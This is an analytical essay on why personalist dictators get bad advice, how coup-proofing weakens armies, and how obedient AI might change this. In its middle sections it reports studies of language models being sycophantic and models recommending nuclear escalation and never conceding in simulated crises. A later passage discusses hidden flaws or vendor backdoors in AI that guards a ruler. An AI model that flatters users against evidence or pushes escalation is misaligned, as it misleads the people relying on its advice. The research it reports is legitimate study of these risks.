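Political scientists have mostly explained bad advice by who chooses the advisers. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, argue that a ruler gets worse information as his control over his advisers grows. In party and military regimes, senior figures usually have to work their way up, and the leader cannot replace all of them. A personalist ruler can fill his inner circle with friends and relatives who are unlikely to overthrow him. These advisers tend to be less able, and because they depend on him entirely, they avoid telling him anything he doesn't want to hear. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect personalists to misread their adversaries' threats more often and to make more foreign policy mistakes.

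A leader may not learn that his army is weak because his adviser is an incompetent friend who doesn't know it, or an expert who is too frightened to say so. *War is Bad Advice* (Radtke, 2014) presents early results that connect both problems to war. In its model, a ruler decides how much power to keep and whether to appoint a competent adviser or a crony. The competent adviser governs better but is more likely to succeed if he attempts a coup. A ruler who keeps all the power always chooses the crony, and one who keeps half or less always chooses the competent adviser.

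The model does not include war, so the connection to conflict rests on data about 2,052 defence ministers between 1945 and 2000. Radtke counts a minister as a crony if, for example, he was an old friend of the leader, rose unusually fast under him or had almost no relevant experience. Across about 600,000 directed dyad-years, having a crony as defence minister raises a state's odds of starting a dispute by about 19 per cent, and a purge raises them by about 13 per cent. When the statistical model includes both factors, the coefficient for personalism falls from 0.14 to 0.01.

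The data would look like this if personalist rule led to conflict through bad advice, but they would look much the same if cronyism and purges were better measures of a ruler's ruthlessness than the personalism index. The effects are largest for states that are weak compared with their opponents and almost disappear for those that are far stronger. This favours the bad-advice explanation, because a weak state needs to know that it is weak, while a very strong one can win without good advice.

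Radtke's main example is Saddam Hussein. His refusal to leave Kuwait was hard to explain by impunity alone. Recordings of his meetings show that he was almost certain Iraqi forces would win against the United States, and most of his senior commanders agreed. Iraqi officials understood that he nearly always severely punished people who brought him bad news.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, explain why a rational ruler would accept bad advice and why it tends to get worse. They describe their work as a theory of regimes prone to major mistakes, not a theory of war. In their model, a ruler does not know whether he is vulnerable to a challenger. He can play safe, at a cost, or take a risk that ends his rule if he is vulnerable. He appoints a lieutenant who reads the situation correctly with probability *θ*, which ranges from ½, a coin toss, to 1. A lieutenant who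 sees danger can report it and earn a wage *w*. He can also assure the ruler that all is well and hope for a reward *R* from the challenger, but he suffers a punishment *π* if the ruler survives. If *q* is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, the lieutenant stays loyal as long as

*R* ≤ *w* + (*w* + *π*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*).

A lieutenant who is better at judging threats is easier to tempt, because he can be surer that the ruler will fall. If *q* is ½, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4, a lieutenant who is right 90 per cent of the time will betray the ruler for any reward above about 1.6, while one who is right 60 per cent of the time needs more than about 4.3. Rulers with more to lose therefore more strongly prefer lieutenants who are less competent but more loyal.

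A ruler who has executed his opponents can expect to be executed if he falls, so he chooses less able advisers and makes worse decisions, including ones that have nothing to do with coups. Egorov and Sonin call this degenerate autocracy. In their model, fear makes advisers more honest because the ruler punishes those who lie to him, whereas Saddam punished people who told him the truth.

### What Putin heard before invading Ukraine

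Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 expecting a quick victory, and its forces withdrew from around Kyiv about five weeks later. Much of the misinformation behind this expectation came from the FSB, the security service that spied on Ukraine. *Russia had a secret plan* (Euromaidan Press, 2022) quotes research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, according to which the FSB's surveys described Ukrainians as apathetic, distrustful of their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. Putin spoke about Ukraine in similar terms in his televised address before the invasion, as RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* points out. But 51 per cent of the people the FSB surveyed believed that Ukraine's army could repel an invasion, so the FSB had some evidence that Ukrainians would resist.

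The FSB also assured officials that Ukraine's government would fall quickly. Its officers were so confident that they spent the last days before the war arranging places to stay in Kyiv, according to Johnson's Russia List's *5 things you need to know about Russia’s intelligence failures*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Analysts quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) found a systemic problem of Russian spies exaggerating their successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors. For example, the spies claimed that a network of agents in Ukraine would actively support an invasion.

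It is unclear whether the FSB's analysts believed their own forecasts. Hot Air's *Russia’s spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* (2022), which excerpts the Post's investigation, reports officials' view that the analysts either failed to foresee how forcefully Ukraine would respond or understood this and did not pass it on. They would have kept quiet to please their superiors only in the second case.

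Putin did hear objections. At a meeting of Russia's Security Council three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Dmitry Kozak, the deputy head of his administration, was the only person to tell him that invading would be a disaster, according to a Guardian investigation relayed by Hvylya. Kozak kept arguing with Putin alone afterwards. He did not yet know whether Putin planned a limited operation or a full-scale war, and the CIA estimated that only a handful of non-military officials knew the details until very late. Secrecy had much the same effect as fear, because experts could not criticise a plan they had not seen. Putin also refused a request from the head of the foreign intelligence service to delay the invasion so that his agency could prepare, according to RUSI research reported in the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*.

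Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because people with no reason to fear Putin made a similar mistake. The CIA and Britain's MI6 foresaw the invasion but assumed that Russia would take over quickly, according to a Guardian investigation republished in the Taipei Times as *The Phone Call* (2026). The Intercept (2022) suggests that high-tech surveillance may have kept American analysts from seeing the damage corruption had done to Russia's army. RUSI's February 2022 article treated Ukrainians' faith in their army as worryingly out of line with professional assessments. An honest adviser with the same evidence might also have told Putin that he would win.

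The evidence of fear is stronger for the period after the invasion began. In March 2022 the White House released an intelligence finding that advisers were misinforming Putin about his army's performance and the effect of sanctions because they were afraid to tell him the truth (Fortune, 2022). The Kremlin dismissed the finding, which concerns how Putin ran the war and so is only indirect evidence about why he started it. American officials later saw no evidence that he had held anyone to account for the misjudgements, according to RFE/RL. If officials are not punished for mistakes that please the leader, they have little reason to be more careful.

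### Whether AI advisers would report bad news

Obedient AI would remove the trade-off between loyalty and competence in Egorov and Sonin's model. A challenger could not tempt it, so a ruler could use the most capable adviser without fearing betrayal. It would also have no job to protect, so it would have no need to exaggerate how many vehicles work. If treachery, incompetence and fear were the only causes of bad advice, AI would make dictators better informed and less likely to start wars they would lose, though it could still encourage them to start wars they would win.

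An AI adviser, however, depends on reports from people who still have jobs to protect. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, makes this argument about China, where purges have reduced the commission that runs the armed forces to Xi Jinping and one other member. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI that draws on their reports will repeat the exaggeration and make it seem objective. Lim thinks that systems fed mainly by sensors, such as those for targeting or tracking submarines, are much less exposed. A ruler could therefore use machines to count a battalion's working vehicles instead of relying on its commander. Sensors would be much less useful for judging whether a neighbour's population will fight, which is what the FSB got wrong.

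Lim searched about 57,000 articles that the Chinese military's newspaper published on AI, command or party control. Many discuss the quality of data for AI, and some discuss fabricated reports, but none links the pressure purges put on officers with the data military AI would use. Lim notes that the newspaper's writers may see the problem but be unable to publish it.

Models also tend to agree with their users, even against good evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. A common explanation, described in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), is that by training chatbots to be helpful, developers inadvertently teach them to go along with users' mistakes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes several tests for sycophancy. Researchers may object to a correct answer and count how often the model switches to a wrong one, or state an opinion and see whether the model repeats it. They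 also check whether a model accepts a user's premises and validates his feelings when it should challenge him.

Models differ greatly in how often they give in to a user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions. A user's wrong opinion changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer on 33 per cent of the eligible questions, and an objection with no content did so on 39 per cent. Such objections changed Mistral 7B's answer on 11 per cent and Gemma 2 9B's on fewer than 1 per cent. These 2026 results concern models far weaker than the ones a government would use, but they show that developers can avoid a high rate.

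In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann used an experiment with 1,500 participants to study how such agreement affects people's decisions. Each participant did ten of thirty tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

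The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Its advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think it gave people enough new information to outweigh its bias. Telling the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the bias to 59 points and weakened the benefit, but did not leave people more divided than those who had no chatbot. On average, 54 other models from eight companies were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were not clearly worse.

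These results suggest that a ruler could learn something even from a biased AI adviser. But a ruler planning an invasion is more committed to his opinion than a volunteer choosing a portfolio. Princeton researchers quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found that a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. That kind of confidence closes the bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to war.

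In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models sided with a seemingly reliable source more often than with a user who disagreed with it. An AI adviser might therefore correct a leader when honest field reports contradict him, but given false reports, it would probably mislead him as his officials do.

### AI models in simulated crises

An AI adviser could also lead a ruler into war without flattering him, if it recommended force too readily. Simulations in 2024 first raised this concern. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Two studies from 2026 used newer models, which developers have also since replaced.

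In the first of them, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

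Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 crossed it in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. An adviser that never suggested conceding anything would be dangerous to a leader whose best option was a poor settlement. But the models were playing leaders in a game with a winner, and they may behave differently when advising a real leader.

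Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models in a role closer to an adviser's. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a state in 151 scenarios written by experts, and repeated every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent of answers.

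The rate also depended on which state the model was advising. Averaged across models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. For three of the models, the rate also rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the question mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike. A leader who describes every quarrel as a fight for survival might therefore get more aggressive advice.

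When a model answered the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these questions, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking again. Neither study tested whether a model would tell a leader that he was about to lose a war.

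### Obeying a leader and agreeing with him

An obedient AI need not tell the leader what he wants to hear. Among human advisers, obedience and frankness don't always go together. Russia's foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, asked Putin to wait but then supported the invasion. Ludwig Beck, a German general, warned that an attack on Czechoslovakia would be disastrous and resigned. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the traitor falsely tells the ruler that he is safe in order to bring him down.

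If a ruler orders obedient AI to give an honest estimate of his chance of winning and list the reasons he might lose, it will. An AI that flattered him by exaggerating his chances would be disobeying. If the honest estimate were 50 per cent, the ruler could still order the attack, and the obedient AI would help him fight.

Some leaders would not want honest advice. A ruler who has already decided may want his advisers' support so that they share responsibility. In BB.LV's *The Guardian* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's investigation, a source says Putin wanted everyone at the Security Council meeting to be part of the decision. A ruler may also avoid news he expects to dislike. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026) reports that Putin dropped the meeting after hearing that the director would tell him Russia's position was deteriorating,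 though this rests on one anonymous source.

Leaders who can still lose their jobs have another motive to suppress unfavourable estimates. After a defeat, colleagues could use a written estimate that the war would probably fail against a general secretary or prime minister. He might tell his AI not to produce such estimates, or to give the cabinet only favourable ones. A ruler whom nobody can remove has less need to do this.

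A leader could also end up with a flattering AI without asking for one. Research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A leader could get the same result by repeatedly replacing models that annoyed him, or by having engineers train one on his approval. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) argues that designers can never fully remove sycophancy from military AI, so users also need training to guard against it. Few officials could insist that a dictator take this training.

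However, participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People who will suffer from their own mistakes may prefer an honest adviser. A ruler who fears defeat therefore has reason to want accurate estimates, but a ruler whom AI has made safe from domestic threats has less reason to care about accuracy.

Even if an AI were honest, if it obeyed only the leader, everyone else would depend on what he chose to pass on. Ministers who once received their own reports from generals and diplomats might have no way to learn that a war was likely to go badly. An AI bound by law or office could give the cabinet or a parliamentary committee the same estimate it gave the leader, and he could not change it alone.

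## Armies weakened to prevent coups

A ruler who gets honest reports about his army may learn that his own orders have weakened it. As Kim notes, any army strong enough to defend a regime against foreign enemies is also strong enough to overthrow it. Many dictators have accepted weaker armies because they feared a coup more than they feared their neighbours. Coup-proofing, as political scientists call these precautions, helps to explain why bosses and strongmen lose so many of their wars. If AI gave such a ruler forces that were both loyal and capable, he could be safe from coups and strong in war, a combination no past personalist could count on.

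### How rulers protect themselves from their own soldiers

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Yet when he wrote, Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq for twenty years and Hafez al-Asad had ruled Syria for almost thirty, despite losing wars. Quinlivan examined how they and the Saudi royal family had stayed in power, and found that they shared five methods.

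All three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion, but such people were few. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, or some 17,000 people in 1988, of whom roughly 2,400 were men aged 20 to 39. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to provide 10,000 soldiers for a single division, even if every man of that age serves. Iraq had about a million men under arms in 1988, so Saddam had to arm many people he did not trust.

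He dealt with them partly through the second method, a parallel army with its own chain of command. Iraq's Republican Guard and the Saudi National Guard are examples. Such a force stays near the capital to keep rebellious troops away from the centres of power. The regimes also ran several security agencies, which spied on the officers and on one another, and spent heavily on all of this.

The remaining method, used by all three states, was to train regular officers well in the technical side of their profession. A skilled officer who considers a coup works out how much force he would need to beat the parallel army and sees that he needs many units. He must then recruit more conspirators, who exchange more messages, which gives the security agencies more chances to catch them.

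These precautions do not make a ruler safe. Syria's parallel army, the Defense Companies, was in effect the personal force of its commander, Asad's brother Rifaat. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, Rifaat tried to succeed him. Other special units moved into Damascus in February 1984 to block Rifaat's four brigades, and the two sides faced each other for weeks until the brothers met and Rifaat gave way. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that the precautions give a ruler time but leave him at risk of a coup throughout his rule.

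### What the army loses

Quinlivan thinks that parallel units often fight well, because they get the best weapons, pay and training. The damage appears when a state has to use its whole army. Just before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria kept them with its most trusted units, so the divisions that opened its surprise offensive had older tanks. Most of Syria's T-62s joined the battle later, in desperate attempts to break through. Separate chains of command also cause problems. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

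Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, traces the damage from coup prevention through promotions, training, command and the sharing of information. Saddam's Iraq did badly on all four when it invaded Iran in 1980. He promoted loyal lieutenant colonels straight to major general and gave them divisions. He sent few officers to train in the Soviet Union, fearing they would become communists there. Recruits to the Popular Army, his party militia, got about two months of instruction, mostly with small arms. Field commanders were afraid to act without permission from Baghdad, and the army and air force could not communicate freely with each other.

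The battle of Mehran in 1986 shows how these rules worked together. Saddam ordered four divisions to seize the lightly defended Iranian town. The Iraqi commander wanted to take the heights around it, but Saddam refused, apparently because doing so would have required elite troops he was keeping to defend Baghdad. The Iranians took the heights and attacked. The commander asked for air support, but his request had to go through Baghdad, and approval arrived after his men had retreated. Saddam recalled him and probably had him executed.

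Iran had already captured the Faw peninsula that year, and Iraq's generals demanded more freedom. Saddam gave that freedom to the Republican Guard. He promoted its officers on merit, had the troops rehearse on full-size copies of Iranian positions and let commanders at the front make decisions. In April 1988 the Guard led an attack that retook Faw within 35 hours and coordinated tanks, artillery, aircraft and landings from the sea for the first time in the war.

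Better practices were only part of the cause. The Iraqis outnumbered the defenders by at least six to one and used nerve gas, and Iran was running out of volunteers. Kenneth Pollack, whom Talmadge cites, thinks Iraqi units were still following scripted plans. But Iraq had better weapons, and sometimes more troops, in earlier battles without achieving anything similar.

Talmadge found a cleaner comparison in South Vietnam, whose leaders generally ran their army much as Saddam ran his. They treated the 1st Division differently, and in several major battles it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. The rest of the army had the same kinds of weapons and recruits and served the same government, so those cannot explain the difference. But the division did no better than the others in the final defeat of 1975, and South Vietnam's leaders may have trusted it because it was already good.

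Studies of many wars also link coup-proofing to poor military performance. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing weakens soldiers' leadership, their initiative and the coordination of their units, and that its effect depends on how much of it a country does compared with its opponent. Narang and Talmadge, in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that regimes that coup-proof are substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after accounting for regime type and material strength. Some of these regimes' rulers may have feared coups because their armies were already divided, and those divisions would themselves hurt performance.

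Buying modern weapons does not undo the harm that coup-proofing does to an army. Saddam had better access to foreign arms than Iran for most of the Iran-Iraq War but got little from them until 1988. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Downes lists the ways coup-proofing does harm and cites in support a 1996 article by Stephen Biddle and Robert Zirkle on technology and civil-military relations in the developing world. A ruler who gives his officers excellent AI systems but forbids them to share data could likewise waste much of what he bought.

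### Why a ruler might prefer the worse general

In Egorov and Sonin's model, challengers can more easily tempt able advisers, so rulers with the most to lose choose the least competent ones. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the original version a "toy model", good for illustrating events but not for precise forecasts.

A general is more dangerous than such an adviser because he can betray the dictator without a challenger bribing him. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can stage a coup and take his place.

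To illustrate how a ruler might weigh the choice, suppose that a loyal but mediocre commander gives him a 40 per cent chance of winning a war and a 2 per cent risk of a coup each year. An able commander raises the chance of victory to 60 per cent and the risk of a coup to 5 per cent. If the country's borders are quiet, the chance of war is 10 per cent each year, and a ruler who loses a war has a 12.5 per cent chance of losing office, the rate Weeks found for personalists. If an invader is trying to depose him, war is certain and the chance of losing office after a defeat is 80 per cent. The table adds the risk of a coup to the risk of losing office through defeat. The last column assumes AI forces that fight as well as the able commander's and never rebel.

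| Yearly risk of losing office | Loyal commander | Able commander | Obedient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet borders** | 2.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| **Invader trying to depose the ruler** | 50% | 37% | 32% |

When the borders are quiet, appointing the mediocre general halves the ruler's risk. Appointing the better one makes sense for the ruler only when losing a war is a greater danger than a coup, and Saddam behaved accordingly. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes his military reforms during the war with Iran to a change in which threats he feared. After that war he dismissed much of the Republican Guard's successful leadership, and Iraq fought badly again in 1991 and 2003.

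Talmadge concludes in *The Dictator's Army* that authoritarian regimes tend to waste their military power when they face serious coup threats, and to adopt effective practices when they face no such threats and have ambitious aims abroad. North Vietnam was an example of the second case. Obedient AI would free any dictator from serious coup threats, and how he used the extra strength would depend on his ambitions.

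### A stronger ruler and his neighbours

In the earlier example of a leader choosing between war and a settlement worth 0.40, a personalist preferred war once his chance of winning passed 51 per cent. He would settle if his army, weakened to prevent coups, had a 40 per cent chance of winning, but attack if a stronger army raised that chance to 60 per cent. Military weakness may therefore have restrained past personalists even where nobody at home could punish them. In that case, a ruler with capable, obedient forces would be willing to fight more often than their record suggests.

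The neighbour can respond with concessions, however. In the example, it also loses 0.05 by fighting, so it will concede up to 0.45 when the ruler's chance of winning is 40 per cent and up to 0.65 when the chance is 60 per cent. If it offers him 0.60, a ruler guarded by AI would need a 66 per cent chance of winning to prefer war, so he accepts. By becoming stronger, he has gained a great deal at his neighbour's expense without fighting.

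War becomes likely if the neighbour doesn't notice the change. Suppose it still thinks the ruler has a 40 per cent chance of winning and refuses to concede more than 0.45. The ruler prefers war if his chance is at least 51 per cent, and it is now 60. Outsiders often misjudge how well an army will fight. Talmadge thinks some accounts written shortly before the 1991 war overstated how much Iraq's military had improved. Satellite photographs can show tanks but not the quality of a drone's software, so a sudden improvement in the software would be easy to miss.

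A neighbour that does notice early has a different reason to fight. It may attack while the ruler is still weak if it expects him to be much stronger in two years and cannot trust his promises about how he will behave then.

A strong ruler should be attacked less often once his forces are in place. Iran's new rulers purged the Shah's officers after the 1979 revolution, and Saddam invaded the following year partly because he thought Iran was too disorganised to resist. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that rulers with weak armies seek alliances or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when they face threats from abroad. Iraq could halt the Iranians at Faw in 1986 only by using more chemical weapons. A ruler with strong conventional forces would need such weapons less, though he might still want them.

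A leader with obedient AI would also have fewer domestic reasons to seek conflict. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states, which gives a ruler who fears a coup some reason to let a war drag on. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that stronger coup-proofing takes away both a leader's incentive and his ability to threaten foreigners as a distraction. Obedient AI would also remove the incentive, but it would leave him better able to carry out the threat.

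The change is therefore mostly good for peace if the ruler wants nothing from his neighbours. An ambitious ruler would make larger demands and often get what he asked for. The risk of war seems highest while his forces are improving faster than his neighbours realise or will tolerate.

Unlike the fear of removal, this mechanism would change existing personalist dictatorships the most, because they have the most military strength to regain. Democracies and party regimes in firm control of their armies already let their officers train and talk to one another, so obedience would add little to their strength, though AI might add to it in other ways.

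### How far machines have replaced soldiers

No country could fight a major war without large numbers of soldiers at the end of 2026. Russia and Ukraine have gone furthest in replacing them. Both armies use enormous numbers of small drones, and by 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties at the front. People still pilot most of them, though software often takes over for the last few hundred metres so that a drone can hit its target even if jamming cuts the pilot's signal. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry, using ground robots and drones that people steered from a distance.

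This kind of automation moves soldiers away from the front but keeps them in the army. Drone crews need people to arm, repair and transport the aircraft, and engineers to change the software and radio frequencies whenever the enemy learns to block them. Each of these people can refuse to work, as a rifleman can refuse to shoot, although refusing is harder for someone who is far from the fighting and sees only part of the operation.

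Holding territory still takes many people. Quinlivan estimates that security forces may need as many as 20 members for every 1,000 inhabitants to impose order by force. At that rate, holding a conquered country of 10 million would take 200,000 soldiers and police. Drones can watch a town and kill people in it, but they cannot yet search its houses, question its residents or run its courts. A ruler could therefore come to depend on human soldiers much less for winning battles than for holding territory.

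Protecting a ruler from a coup is easier than conquest. The guard only has to hold a palace, a few ministries and the roads into the capital until the plotters give up. Machines could probably do much of that before they could replace an army. By Talmadge's account, when Saddam turned the Republican Guard into a real fighting force, he created a new Special Republican Guard from its original members to protect him in Baghdad. A dictator guarded by reliable machines could strengthen his army with less fear of a coup, letting his human officers train, talk to one another and win promotion on merit. Fairly modest automation might therefore give him a much stronger army of human soldiers.

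The soldiers would still be people, and a competent army that disliked the leader's war could refuse to fight it or even defeat his guard. Saddam distrusted even the arrangement that had won him Faw, and he dismissed many of the generals responsible as soon as he no longer needed them.

### The people who control the machines

A ruler guarded by AI depends on whoever can change the AI's instructions. Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups Quinlivan quotes, defined a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to take control of the rest. Software that commands every armed machine in a country would be the most critical part, and a handful of people might be enough to infiltrate it. An engineer who could redirect this software would not have to persuade any brigade commanders, and the security agencies would have no long chain of messages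 to intercept.

The ruler then faces the same choice between loyalty and competence when he picks who looks after the guard's software. An engineer who can find a hidden flaw in it can also put one there. A cousin is less likely to betray him but also less likely to notice if someone else does. The ruler's small circle of trusted people would go further than before. Saddam's 2,400 tribesmen were too few to fill a division but could easily have staffed a control room, although most would not have known how to run it.

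The ruler could apply the old precautions to the new specialists, for example by giving two teams separate forces and forbidding them to communicate. Drones from one system would then be unable to call for help from the other, which would bring back the damage Talmadge describes. A better design might require several people to approve any change to the AI's instructions. But if those people can also block changes the ruler wants, they have become the kind of check he acquired the AI to avoid.

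Dictators whose countries cannot build advanced AI would have to buy it from a foreign company or government, which might keep a hidden way to control it or stop supplying repairs and updates during a war. Buying tanks from Moscow also carried the risk of losing repairs, but little risk of hidden control, since a tank's crew decided where to point it.

AI could reduce the ruler's dependence on specialists by writing, testing and repairing its own software. It could also inspect the work of human engineers, and an obedient system would report tampering to the ruler. But he would need to trust the system, and he probably could not tell whether its makers had built it to obey him or someone else. If they had built it to obey him, the specialists' hold over him would weaken over time. They would be most dangerous to him in the early years, when he most needed their help.

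AI bound by law or office would also end much of the trade-off between a competent army and safety from coups. If it guarded a government against mutiny, civilian leaders who fear their generals could let them build a competent army. The AI's engineers would remain a danger to that government too, but it could have courts, legislators and rival agencies watch them. A personalist dictator who gave such institutions any real power over the AI guarding him would no longer be unchecked.

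## Threats and promises that adversaries can believe

As Goemans objected, studies of who starts disputes leave out the opponent, who decides whether to give way or fight. This matters because opponents have more reason to believe a leader's threats and promises if people who can remove him would punish him for going back on them.

### How fear of punishment makes a threat credible

Suppose a leader publicly threatens war over an island, and the other side refuses to hand it over. He expects to lose 10 by fighting. If he would lose nothing by backing down, he will back down, and an opponent who knows this can ignore the threat. If his colleagues would punish him for backing down with a loss of 15, he prefers to fight, so the opponent has good reason to give way. A penalty of 5 would be too small to make him fight, but it would discourage him from bluffing, so any threat he did make would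 be better evidence that he meant it.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader keeps choosing whether to attack, back down or escalate. The domestic penalty for backing down, called an audience cost, grows as the public confrontation goes on. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, so Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies. Audience costs can also cause a war if both leaders commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is.

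Weeks argued in 2008 that many dictators can make credible threats in the same way. People inside the regime must dislike retreat and be able and willing to remove the leader, and foreigners must be able to see that his position depends on them. Elections and a free press aren't necessary, since a politburo knows when its leader has backed down. In 1963 the London Times ran the headline "Mr. Khrushchev to Keep His Job", implying that the decision was not his. Foreigners who followed North Korea, by contrast, learned that Kim Il Sung had once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

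### How often targets resist

If opponents believe a threat, they should resist it less often. Weeks tested this by checking whether the target responded with a military threat or action of its own in 1,582 militarized disputes between 1946 and 1999. She controlled for military capabilities, alliances, distance and the issue at stake. The table gives her estimates for a typical dispute over a government's policy.

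| Regime that started the dispute | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy whose ruling family can replace the king | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Targets resist personalists about 1.8 times as often as they resist democracies or single-party regimes. The difference from democracies is statistically significant for personalists but not for military regimes. The results held when Weeks left out states with many conflicts, such as Iraq, North Korea, Israel and the United States. She used Geddes's categories, so the personalist group includes both bosses and strongmen.

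These figures make personalists' record look worse than a count of disputes does. In Weeks's later pooled model, a boss's odds of starting a dispute are 1.91 times a democracy's. If targets also resist 1.8 times as often, disputes in which both sides threaten or use force would be about 3.4 times as common. This estimate is rough because the two analyses classify regimes differently.

Targets might also resist personalists because coup-proofing has weakened the personalists' armies in ways that the usual measures of military power don't capture. Weeks replied that an initiator's share of military capabilities didn't predict resistance even among other regimes, where the measure should be more accurate. But material resources may be a poor measure of how well any army fights, so her reply doesn't rule this explanation out.

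### Whether audiences punish bluffs

The strongest criticism of audience costs comes from historical cases. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so that they can retreat. Publics care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier threat, and they worry about national honour even when the leader has made no threat. Authoritarian governments don't interpret democratic threats as the theory assumes.

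Khrushchev's withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 shows how hard it is to tell whether colleagues are angry at a leader for breaking his word or for retreating at all. Newspapers reported that he faced criticism at home, but critics who wanted to keep the missiles would have objected to the withdrawal whatever he had said beforehand. The reason for his colleagues' anger may not matter much to a leader deciding whether to retreat, but it matters for signalling. If they would punish him equally for retreating without having made a threat, making the threat gives his opponent no more reason to believe him.

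The statistical evidence has problems too. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Goemans cites research arguing that the start of a crisis is a poor proxy for a threat. Some disputes begin with a border clash that nobody intended as a demand, so a target that ignores the clash has not given in. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) argue that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, which are especially likely to escalate, so their leaders can choose more carefully which crises to enter. Weeks controls for the issue at stake, which deals with part of this problem. Territory is also a less convincing explanation for bosses, because they stand out in disputes about other matters in Kim's data.

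Leaders who fear punishment for bluffing will avoid bluffs, so historians may find few leaders who were punished even if the fear is real. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* instead estimates audience costs from states' behaviour over time. It finds that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, partly because they discourage opponents from starting disputes. The working version, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, explains that the net effect could have gone either way, since a leader with high audience costs may avoid disputes he might have to abandon, or may start more of them because he expects his opponents to give in.

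This evidence supports Weeks's general argument more strongly than the exact figures in her table. Her study shows that targets resist personalists more often, but it doesn't show that they resist because they disbelieve the threats.

### Cheap wars and cheap bluffs

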